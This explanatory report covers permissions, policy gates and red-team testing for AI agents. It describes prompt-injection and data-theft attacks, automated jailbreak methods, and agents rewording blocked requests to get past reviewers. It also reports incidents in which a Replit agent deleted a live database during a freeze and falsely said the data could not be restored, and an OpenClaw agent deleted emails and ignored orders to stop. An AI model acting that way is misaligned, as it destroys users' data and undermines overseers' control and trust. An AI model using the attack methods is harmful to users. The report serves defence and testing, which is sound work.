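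Reading, drafting and sending need separate permissions because their effects differ. Reading exposes information to the agent. Drafting changes nothing outside the mailbox, and the user can correct a bad draft. Sending delivers the message to someone else. Google describes none of Gmail's permission scopes as allowing drafts without sending, so a developer who wants an assistant that drafts but never sends has to impose that limit elsewhere. One way is to write a small program that holds the credential and gives the agent a "draft" function but no "send" function. The agent must not have access to the credential, or it could bypass the program. The scopes also don't distinguish between colleagues and strangers as recipients, so that check has to happen outside the credential too.

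Permissions tend to widen over time. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a broad "Reader" role because it only has to find problems. When they later want the agent to fix the problems too, they add write access, usually more than the work requires, and rarely review the decision. Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and writing, with the more powerful role active only while a particular job needs it. The extra access has to expire automatically, or it becomes permanent in practice. OpenAI similarly recommends giving each task its own digital token, which the agent's software exchanges for short-lived credentials that work for one resource and one kind of action.

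The problem appears to be growing, or at least security experts are taking it more seriously. In its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models, OWASP ranked "excessive agency" sixth, using the term for giving an agent more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. OWASP (2026) ranks it third. According to Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, earlier editions did not compare the community's ranking with a large set of incidents that had actually happened. The new one does, and he says the two agree most clearly on excessive agency.

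### Reversible and irreversible actions

A person who asks an assistant to delete old emails could mean either of two Gmail commands. One moves a message to the bin, where the user can recover it for 30 days, according to Nylas, which sells software for connecting to email services. The other deletes the message immediately and permanently. Google's *Method* page for permanent deletion advises developers to use the bin instead, and the command works only with the full scope. Nylas also describes a version that permanently deletes up to 1,000 messages per request.

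If the assistant picks the wrong messages, the user can restore them from the trash in a few minutes, but may lose them if the assistant deleted them permanently. An assistant without the full scope can't permanently delete messages, however badly it misreads the request. The user loses little by withholding that scope, since narrower scopes cover everything else, according to Google. The protection does depend on someone noticing the mistake within 30 days, which may not happen with messages that people consult once a year.

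OpenAI suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. An assistant that can only move files to the bin can cause at most a disruption that people can repair, but one that can also empty the bin can cause permanent loss.

Reading can be irreversible too. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval for each reply limits what the agent can send, but it doesn't undo the agent's reading of a sensitive record or prevent the contents from leaking in other ways.

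Few of the actions that agents take seem to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. About 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 per cent of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement.

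Even 0.8 per cent is about 8,000 calls in this sample alone. The share is uncertain because privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the data by hand, and some of the actions may have been simulations. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers can often restore an earlier version of their work, so the share may be higher in an ordinary office.

In the same data, the type of action is a poor guide to its danger. Claude rated each call's risk from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, installing fixes on live web applications 3.6, and automatically sending meeting reminders 1.7. A permission for all "reading" or all "sending" covers actions with very different consequences.

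### A permission table for the office assistant

The table below shows one way to set permissions for the office assistant from the earlier example when it works on a single project. The assistant acts with the employee's authority and can never do more than she can. If several entries apply to a call, the harness applies the strictest, and it refuses any call that the table doesn't cover.

| Action | Goes ahead | Needs her approval | Refused | Reversible? |
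|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Messages filed under the project | The rest of her mailbox | Anyone else's mailbox | No, once the contents have spread |
| Draft a message | New drafts | Changes to drafts she wrote | Drafts in anyone else's mailbox | Yes, for a new draft |
| Send inside the firm | Plain text to people already in the conversation | Attachments, new recipients and mailing lists | Files the recipient may not open | No |
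| Send outside the firm | Nothing | Every message | Files marked confidential | No |
| Archive a file | Files that only the project team uses | Files that another department uses | Files outside the project folder | Yes |
| Delete a file (move it to the bin) | Temporary files that the assistant made for this task | Other project files | Contracts, and files outside the project folder | Yes, until someone empties the bin |
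| Empty the bin | Nothing | Nothing | Always | No |

Mailing lists need approval because an address inside the firm may pass messages on to people outside it. Software can check most of the other conditions, but only if the firm keeps good records. For example, if the drive doesn't record which departments use a file, the harness can't apply the archiving rule.

Suppose the employee first asks the assistant to find the project's handover date and tell her colleague Priya, who is already in the email conversation about it. The assistant searches the project's messages, drafts a reply and sends it to Priya as plain text. The employee doesn't have to approve any of these steps.

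She then asks the agent to permanently delete some old presentations because the team needs the space. The agent needs her approval to move them to the bin, so it shows her the list and she agrees. The harness blocks it from emptying the bin, because the bin on a shared drive also holds her colleagues' files and a mistake there would be permanent. She has to finish the deletion herself, which is a small nuisance, and a firm short of storage might reasonably choose a looser rule.

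Her third request, to "clear out the project and let everyone know", is ambiguous in two ways. If the model interprets "clear out" as "archive", it moves the team's own files without asking, and she can delete them from the archive later if that is what she meant. If it interprets the phrase as "delete", it shows her the list before doing anything and leaves the contracts where they are. "Everyone" could mean the project team, in which case the model sends a short message at once, or it could include the client, in which case it shows her the message first.

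The assistant can't learn what she meant from the table, but the table makes most wrong guesses easy to notice or undo. The message to the team is an exception, because nobody can take it back if it announces the wrong thing. It would be better for the assistant to ask her before starting, but whether it does depends on the model's training. Anthropic studied why its programming agent stopped work of its own accord and found that about 13 per cent of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

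### Permissions that are dangerous together

All three requests came from the employee. Suppose instead that a client's email contains a hidden instruction to collect the firm's price lists and send them to an outside address. Under the table's rules, the assistant may read that email and any price lists in the project's messages. Only the rule about sending outside the firm could stop the lists from reaching the attacker. If the employee had grown tired of approving messages to clients and let them all through, the attacker could have stolen the lists without breaking into anything.

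The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three abilities that together make this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Because of prompt injection, an attacker only needs to get text in front of an agent that has the other two abilities. The theft fails if any one is missing, because the attacker needs data worth stealing, a way to give the agent instructions, and a channel for sending the data out.

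An agent can send information out in ways that are easy to miss. Willison points out that it can pass information to an attacker by requesting a web page, loading an image or giving the user a link to click. If the firm later gave the office assistant a tool for looking things up online, the rule about outside email would no longer cover every channel. A single tool can supply all three abilities. Researchers found that a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, could read comments from any member of the public, open private projects and publish changes.

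By mid-2025 Willison had listed well over a dozen products with this kind of weakness, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack. The companies fixed most of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data could be sent out. People who combine tools from different suppliers don't get such fixes, because no single supplier is responsible for the combination.

Willison also wrote that an attacker could "easily" trick such an agent. That claim is now too strong for the best models, since single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 rarely worked in the public test described earlier. But persistent attackers succeeded much more often, which supports his argument that a filter advertised as catching 95 per cent of attacks isn't good enough. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* shows that he was still writing about the problem in 2026.

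Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things. Meta's rule therefore covers data theft and also a hidden instruction to delete the project's files, which would do harm without sending any data out.

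Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant attacked through a spam message. The developer could let the assistant process email only from trusted senders, keep it away from real data (for instance, by running it in a test environment), or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them. The first option would stop the office assistant from reading most clients' email, and the second would make it useless for real work, so restricting what it sends is the most practical. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. For example, it might search the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens any internal files.

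An agent's combination of permissions can change without anyone deciding to change it. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. It recommends blocking the new function until someone has reviewed it, both alone and together with the agent's other tools.

The main objection to these rules is that useful agents often need all three abilities. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, look things up in private files and send replies. Meta concedes that its rule will be hard to apply to some popular uses, such as background agents, where stopping for a person's approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Requiring approval also gives less protection than it seems to, since a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

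The objection is a good reason not to treat the rule as a ban. But the three abilities come in degrees, and a developer can narrow each of them without removing any. The office assistant's table does this by limiting the assistant's reading to one project and requiring approval for every message that leaves the firm. The assistant still breaks Meta's rule on a strict reading, because it reads strangers' email, has access to private files and can archive some of them without supervision. Requiring approval to archive those files would satisfy the rule but would probably be a mistake, because the employee can easily reverse a wrong archive, and every extra request for approval makes her less likely to read a request to message a stranger.

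## How a permission is enforced

The employee in the earlier example doesn't want the office assistant to delete project files without her permission. She could put that in her instructions and rely on the model to follow them. The harness could instead pause before each deletion so that a reviewer, either the employee or a second model, can approve or reject it. Software outside the model could also check each deletion against a rule and block any that she hasn't approved. These three methods enforce the same restriction but fail in different ways.

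### Telling the model

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI programming agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the project was under a "code and action freeze", and his instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". He had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it (SFist, 2025). The agent deleted a live database anyway. According to its own output, the lost records covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

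The freeze doesn't seem to have limited what the agent could do. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in the development environment had deleted data from the production database, which holds the live records. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production ones. An agent with no credential for the production database could not have deleted its data, whatever the model did. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code, which suggests that the freeze had been only an instruction.

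Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. When asked why it had ignored him, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". Many headlines repeated the word, but this explanation is just more text from the same model, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ignored him.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had a similar problem in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages people's email and calendars. She asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware. The agent started deleting emails anyway. She twice told it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer it was working on and shut the program down. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the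 keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete them.

Yue says the agent lost her instruction during compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness condenses the older parts, and details can drop out. The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was much bigger. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called moving the agent to it a "rookie mistake".

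Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent needed only to read her email. If the agent had been given a read-only credential, the mail service would have rejected every deletion, even after the model had lost her instruction. Her orders to stop failed because they were also instructions to the model. Shutting down the program worked because it did not depend on the model.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often instructions fail, which two incidents in the news can't show. They tested an open-weight model with 26 billion weights on τ²-bench, a simulated customer service desk where the agent's instructions include the company's written policy. In the airline version, 66.3 per cent of the tool calls that changed something broke the policy, or 36.8 per cent on a looser reading of its rule about customer confirmation. In the retail version, the figure was 30.8 per cent.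 Leading models may well do better, but these failures occurred without an attacker or an overfull inbox.

### Asking a person

An approval prompt enforces Yue's instruction by making the harness hold the tool call until someone answers, so the model can't skip the pause. A programming agent may produce dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, most of them for safe, routine commands.

Users of Claude Code now approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from the 93 per cent the company reported earlier. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. They evidently push back on questions that seem worth their attention, and individual permission prompts rarely seem worth it.

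Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

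The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no data of their own to lose, so someone guarding a real company database would probably do better than 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting an alternative to manual approval. The decline over a session is more convincing because the artificial conditions were the same for early and late prompts.

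Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", the name of a programming language (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Such a rule approves in advance any deletion that an agent puts inside a Python program.

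### Asking another model

Both companies now let a second model answer most of these prompts. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works inside a sandbox where it can read files but change only those in an agreed folder. It needs approval for anything else, such as contacting a blocked website. In auto-review mode, a separate Codex agent decides whether to grant the request, based on what the user wanted, the security policy and the action's likely effect. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found another way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

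In Claude Code's auto mode, tools that can't change anything run without review, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. So do edits to files in the current project, which programmers can usually undo. A classifier checks nearly everything else in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same material before deciding.

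The two reviewers also receive different evidence. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the tool calls with their results. Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own prose so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removed tool results because they may contain a prompt injection. But if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

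When the reviewer refuses a request, the agent is told to find a safer method and not to work around the block. Claude Code returns the decision to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops after three in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews. Without such a limit, an agent could keep rewording a dangerous request until the reviewer approved it by mistake.

The developers have published these error rates:

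| Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers answering Claude Code prompts | 86.4% of planted commands | Not reported |
| Claude Code auto mode, first published tests | 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped; 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data thefts | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | 11% of the commands planted for the testers; 7% of attacks designed to defeat it | Not reported |
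| Codex auto-review, April 2026 | 9.7% of artificial cases of overstepping; 0.7% of prompt injections in three categories | At most about 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

The table can't be used to rank the two products because their tests differ too much. The 17 per cent figure comes from a small sample, with about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. But it comes from real sessions, whereas OpenAI invented its dangerous cases because its own traffic contained too few. The Codex figure for false alarms is a maximum because some requests that users approved, perhaps by habit, may have deserved refusal. The rate for prompt injections caught was lower, at 90.2 per cent, when Trębacz and colleagues included more kinds of attack, such as destructive deletions, but they consider most of the extra misses not serious enough to block.

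Claude Code's two stages show the usual trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. The first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent of the actions that overstepped and blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The rule "do not delete without permission" also depends on judging correctly what the user has authorised.

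In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier had let through. Adding the testers' blocks to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The case for keeping a human reviewer is stronger when that person is paying attention. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several of its plans, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

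Evidence from real use is more ambiguous. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in the work they do or how careful they are. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against its latest models without that protection, so the test shows little about how much the reviewer adds.

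If Codex deletes a file in a folder it is already allowed to change, it doesn't need to leave the sandbox and nobody reviews the deletion. The sandbox settings and tool rules determine whether such a deletion needs permission.

### Turning a written policy into a check

Software outside the model can apply a fixed condition to every deletion, but someone first has to turn the written policy into conditions that software can test. Yu and colleagues, who work at a company called Corners, built NOMOS to do most of this automatically. It has four steps:

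1. Software divides the policy document into clauses, such as "get the user's permission before deleting a file".
2. A language model translates each clause into candidate rules, using a fixed list of conditions that a person has prepared. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. Software checks the candidates for defects, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps those that most of the five attempts produced.
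4. Software writes out the surviving rules, each with the clause it came from.

A finished rule has five parts:

*r* = (identifier, type, tools, condition, clause)

There are two types of rule. A "forbidden" rule blocks a tool while its condition is true, and a "precondition" rule blocks a tool until its condition is true. They can give different results when information is missing. If permission to delete is a precondition and the system has no record of it, the rule blocks the deletion. A rule that forbids deletion while the user objects would allow the same call, because the system has no record of an objection either.

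When the agent proposes a call, a program called a gate compares it with the rules:

*check*(tool, arguments, facts) → allow, or block under rule *r*

The gate takes facts only from the results of real tool calls and from what the user writes. If a hidden instruction makes the agent claim that the user has approved a deletion, the gate ignores the claim. A real approval works once, so the agent has to ask again if it retries. Both the rule and the record of approval sit outside the model's conversation, so compaction can't remove them. A gate like this on Yue's inbox would have blocked the deletions because she had never approved them.

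The third step of NOMOS was essential because some of the candidate rules were defective. One clause required the agent to identify the customer at the start of a conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. The blocked tools included those needed to identify the customer, so no conversation could have got past the rule. Another candidate required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight. Such defects affected 37 per cent of the airline candidates and 13 per cent of the retail ones. After repairs, rejections and the merging of duplicates, the 79 airline candidates were reduced to 10 rules and the 53 retail candidates to five.

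Other errors can't be found by reading the rule alone. A telephone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. NOMOS produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time agents should make them. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by applying the rule to recorded conversations that had ended well, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. This check requires suitable recordings, and a rule that wrongly allows actions wouldn't stand out in the same way.

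### Checking a call against evidence

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) writes its rules in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to check mathematical proofs. An AI tool drafts the rules from the written policy and people correct them. For three kinds of customer service, this produced 45 rules covering 43 tools.

When the agent proposes a call, LEANGUARD first takes a snapshot of the relevant records from the company's own system, so it doesn't have to trust the agent's description of them. It then applies three kinds of rule. A permit puts the action in a class that the agent may perform. A requirement adds a condition, and a prohibition rules the action out. The decision is:

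allow ⇔ at least one permit holds, and every requirement holds, and no prohibition applies, and no check fails through missing or faulty data

The office assistant might have a permit to delete files in the project folder, a requirement to get the employee's confirmation, and a prohibition on deleting contracts. A broad permit can't override the requirement or the prohibition. The call would also fail if the drive didn't report the file's type.

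Rules can also require that an event happened earlier, that a condition held at the previous relevant event, or that it has held since some event. For example, the assistant might have to read a file before deleting it. A confirmation applies only to the exact action the person saw, and it lapses if the relevant records change before the action runs. LEANGUARD also records an approved call before sending it. If the connection then fails and nobody knows whether the action took place, the agent can't simply repeat it.

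A refusal can include the rule that the call broke and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. With these hints, agents made 719 blocked calls in the customer service tests, compared with 983 when they were told only that the call had not run. Lean can also search for a corrected call and prove that the policy allows it. It found one for 88 of 252 refusals caused by wrong details in the call, usually one that sent the refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran this search afterwards on recorded refusals, so no agent has yet received these corrections.

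Both systems decide mainly whether a call may run. Out-of-band enforcement, which Millstone and colleagues propose, also controls what the call returns. A program between the agent and the company's systems can narrow a request before passing it on, and remove records or fields from the answer before the model reads them. The owner of the data sets the maximum permissions for any agent, and the person who builds a particular agent can only reduce them. The program can permit a request to delete a file, deny it, or hold it until a decision arrives through a channel that the agent can't read or forge. If no decision comes in time, the program denies the request.

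### Separating instructions from data

*Defeating prompt injections by design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that tries to prevent prompt injection by keeping the user's instructions separate from untrusted text. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts the information the program needs, but it cannot use tools.

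Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find the handover date in a client's email and send it to her colleague Priya. The first model writes a program with three steps: fetch the email, get the date from it, and send the date to Priya. The second model reads the email and returns a date. If the email contains a hidden instruction to delete the project folder, the instruction cannot add a fourth step, because the model that wrote the program never read the email.

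The email can still affect the values the program handles. If the employee had asked the assistant to delete whatever files the client listed, an attacker could have changed the list. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may see it, and software checks the labels before each tool call. A policy could require the employee to confirm any deletion where the file names came from someone else's email.

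This separation gives less protection against failures like Replit's and OpenClaw's, because no outsider had planted anything. The model that reads only trusted instructions can still misunderstand them and write a program that deletes too much, and then only the check on the tool call would prevent the deletion.

### What the checks achieved

All of these systems greatly reduced failures in their developers' own tests, but most of them also left more ordinary work unfinished:

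| System and test | Failures, without → with the check | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, airline customer service | 66.3% → 2.6% of calls that changed something broke the policy | About the same or better |
| NOMOS, banking under prompt injection | 46.5% → 0% of attacks succeeded | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| LEANGUARD, customer service | At least 33 → 0 forbidden calls ran | 72.7% → 70.9% |
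| LEANGUARD, direct prompt injection | 57.9% → 5.9% of attacks succeeded | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| Out-of-band enforcement, simulated business systems | 57.6% → 0.2% of trials exposed protected data or had a forbidden effect | 79.1% → 60.9% |

Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero with some models. The task completion rate was 77 per cent with CaMeL in its main configuration, compared with 84 per cent without it. Across six configurations, CaMeL lowered the rate by 3 to 32 percentage points.

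LEANGUARD's zero in customer service confirms only that the software works as designed, because that row counts calls that the Lean policy forbids, and LEANGUARD blocks exactly those calls. A separate AI judge, which looked for breaches of the original written policy, flagged 9.7 per cent of conversations without LEANGUARD and 6.5 per cent with LEANGUARD and its hints. Some of those flags were the judge's mistakes, but others concerned requirements that nobody had put into Lean.

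The fall from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent comes mostly from a very strict policy. Sankar and colleagues gave the agent no permission to change anything, so ordinary tasks that needed a change failed along with the attacks. In the telecoms part of the test, where ordinary tasks rarely need changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75 per cent while the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. A company that allowed more changes would get more work done but should expect weaker protection than the table shows.

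NOMOS had a similar problem in a simulated office messaging system. One set of its rules let 15 of 105 attacks succeed. An automatic repair to the rules stopped all 15 but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent. Yu and colleagues found that, across their tests, nearly all of the drop in completed tasks came from tasks where the agent has to act on something it reads, such as an account number in a bill. A gate that requires the user to name the account will block payment of genuine bills as well as fraudulent ones.

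Out-of-band enforcement lowered the completion rate from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent, but the first figure includes tasks that the agent finished while exposing protected data. When Millstone and colleagues counted only tasks completed safely, the rate rose by 21.8 percentage points with enforcement (95 per cent interval 9.5 to 35.2). They did not test long-lasting requests for human approval, so the results don't show how well the system would handle a deletion that waits overnight for approval.

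### What a proof guarantees

Sankar and colleagues prove that whenever LEANGUARD allows a call, the call satisfies the policy as written in Lean, given the evidence and history that LEANGUARD has. The proof covers every possible history, not just those in the tests, and Lean checks it once, when someone builds the policy. So the agent can't cause any change that the policy forbids, provided that the evidence matches the real state of the company's systems and that every call with consequences passes through LEANGUARD. The second condition is hard to meet, since agents can act through paths that bypass a checkpoint on tool calls.

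Millstone and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the order in which their software finds the matching rules doesn't affect its decision, and that the person who builds an agent can't give it more access than the data's owner allowed. Both proofs take the written rules as given, but neither depends on how the model behaves. That is an advantage over using a model as a reviewer, because the reviewer's error rate may change with every new attack.

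The software enforces a rule as written, even if the rule is wrong. Suppose the firm lets the office assistant delete temporary files without asking, and the rule defines a temporary file as anything in a folder called "temp". If a colleague has put a signed contract there, the assistant may delete it, and the proof still holds. Similarly, NOMOS's rules in the banking test allowed payments to anyone in the account's history, and in 8 of 288 attacks the agent diverted money to one of those people. These cases don't count as successful attacks in the table because the attacker's own account received nothing.

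False evidence about the state of the system has the same effect. A rule may correctly forbid deleting files that another department uses, but if the drive has no record that the legal department uses a file, LEANGUARD won't block the deletion under that rule. Confirmations can be false too. In the customer service tests, a model stood in for the screen on which a customer approves an action, and it sometimes recorded approvals incorrectly. LEANGUARD then allowed the calls, as its policy required. The proof covers whether an unused confirmation exists, but not whether software interpreted the customer's words correctly. It also can't establish that someone who clicked "approve" had read the request, so approval fatigue remains a problem for enforced rules that depend on a person's permission.

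Harmful text can also pass through a call that the policy allows. The office assistant may send Priya a plain text message without asking, because she is a colleague and already in the conversation. If a hidden instruction in a client's email tells the assistant to give her a false bank account number for the final payment, the message still satisfies the rules on tool, recipient and format. In the customer service and travel parts of the prompt injection test, attacks that aimed to put harmful content in the agent's written answer succeeded in 30.2 per cent of cases with LEANGUARD and 41.0 per cent without it. CaMeL has the same weakness when the employee asks for information from an email, because the false number arrives as ordinary data. A classifier checking the outgoing message could not distinguish the false number from a real one by its appearance.

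## How guardrails are tested

The tests of NOMOS, LEANGUARD and out-of-band enforcement counted both the failures that got past the guardrail and the ordinary tasks that agents still finished. A developer who reports only one of these counts can make a bad guardrail look good.

### Three measures

To test a guardrail, a developer needs harmful cases that it should stop and legitimate cases that it should leave alone. A case can be a request for information or an action such as a payment. The main measures are:

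- the share of harmful cases that the guardrail lets through
- the share of legitimate cases that it blocks
- the share of legitimate tasks that the user or agent completes.

The last two can change independently, because an agent may fail at a task that nothing blocked, or recover from a wrongful block by asking the user to confirm.

Tests of a guardrail need to measure both how many attacks it stops and how many ordinary tasks it still allows. An office assistant that refuses every request would get a perfect score on the first measure, and one that allows everything would get a perfect score on the second, but neither would have a useful guardrail. LEANGUARD's strict policy against prompt injection had a milder form of the first problem, since it stopped most attacks but also most of the ordinary tasks.

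A single figure may also not be enough to show that a guardrail has improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large gain if Astra still answers as many legitimate security questions as Sol, but the refusal rate doesn't measure that. A raw count is even harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, a number that depends heavily on how many attacks people tried.

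### How testers attack limits on information

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers. They start with requests that the developer's policy forbids, try to get the model to answer them, and check whether the answers contain real harmful detail. Checking often requires specialist knowledge, so the British institute's team for biological misuse combined experts in jailbreaks with experts in biosecurity.

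Software can make many more attempts to get past a guardrail than a person can. One model writes a disguised request, the target model answers, and another model grades the answer. The attacking model then revises its request and tries again. Experts often test both by hand and with software. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's staff asking a model how to make a lethal mixture. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe.

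*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of four families of automated attack on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Fixed disguises for the requests almost always failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. A developer who tests only a fixed list of known tricks will therefore overestimate a guardrail's strength. The study may have undercounted successes, because a panel of three models rechecked only the apparent successes. This removes false alarms but can't recover harmful answers that the first grader missed.

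The attackers in Anthropic's bounty programme looked for a universal jailbreak. Testers do this by taking an attack that works on one question, trying it on others, and revising it until it works on nearly all of them. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

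The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The jailbroken models gave answers nearly as accurate as those of similar models with no safeguards. How long an expert needs to break a system is therefore a more informative measure than whether it can be broken.

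| System and subject | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| A leading system, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another, released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful subjects | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, malicious hacking | About 6 hours |

The first two rows come from the trends report. The next two come from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, and the last comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

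Developers have made some safeguards much harder to break, but mainly where they have invested in them. Greater capability alone doesn't make a model robust. When the institute compared models' scores on hard science questions with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

These times are for experts, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. But a novice may be able to copy an existing attack instead, and these times don't measure how long that would take. The ten-minute jailbreak, for example, used a weakness that was already public.

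Test results also depend on how much access the testers have. OpenAI has given the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also turned some protections off so that the testers could attack the others separately. According to a summary of OpenAI's documentation by Penligent, a security vendor, some of the institute's attacks on GPT-5.6 took only hours with extensive access of this kind, and the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch.

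GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a comparison by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, which estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while FAR.AI's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed. Both sets of results can be right, because a team with more inside knowledge may still find an attack that works.

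Developers' results may become easier to compare. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released the first version of a common method for rating how serious a cybersecurity jailbreak is, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

### Testing each layer and each version

A test result applies only to the version tested. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying how well the final set-up worked.

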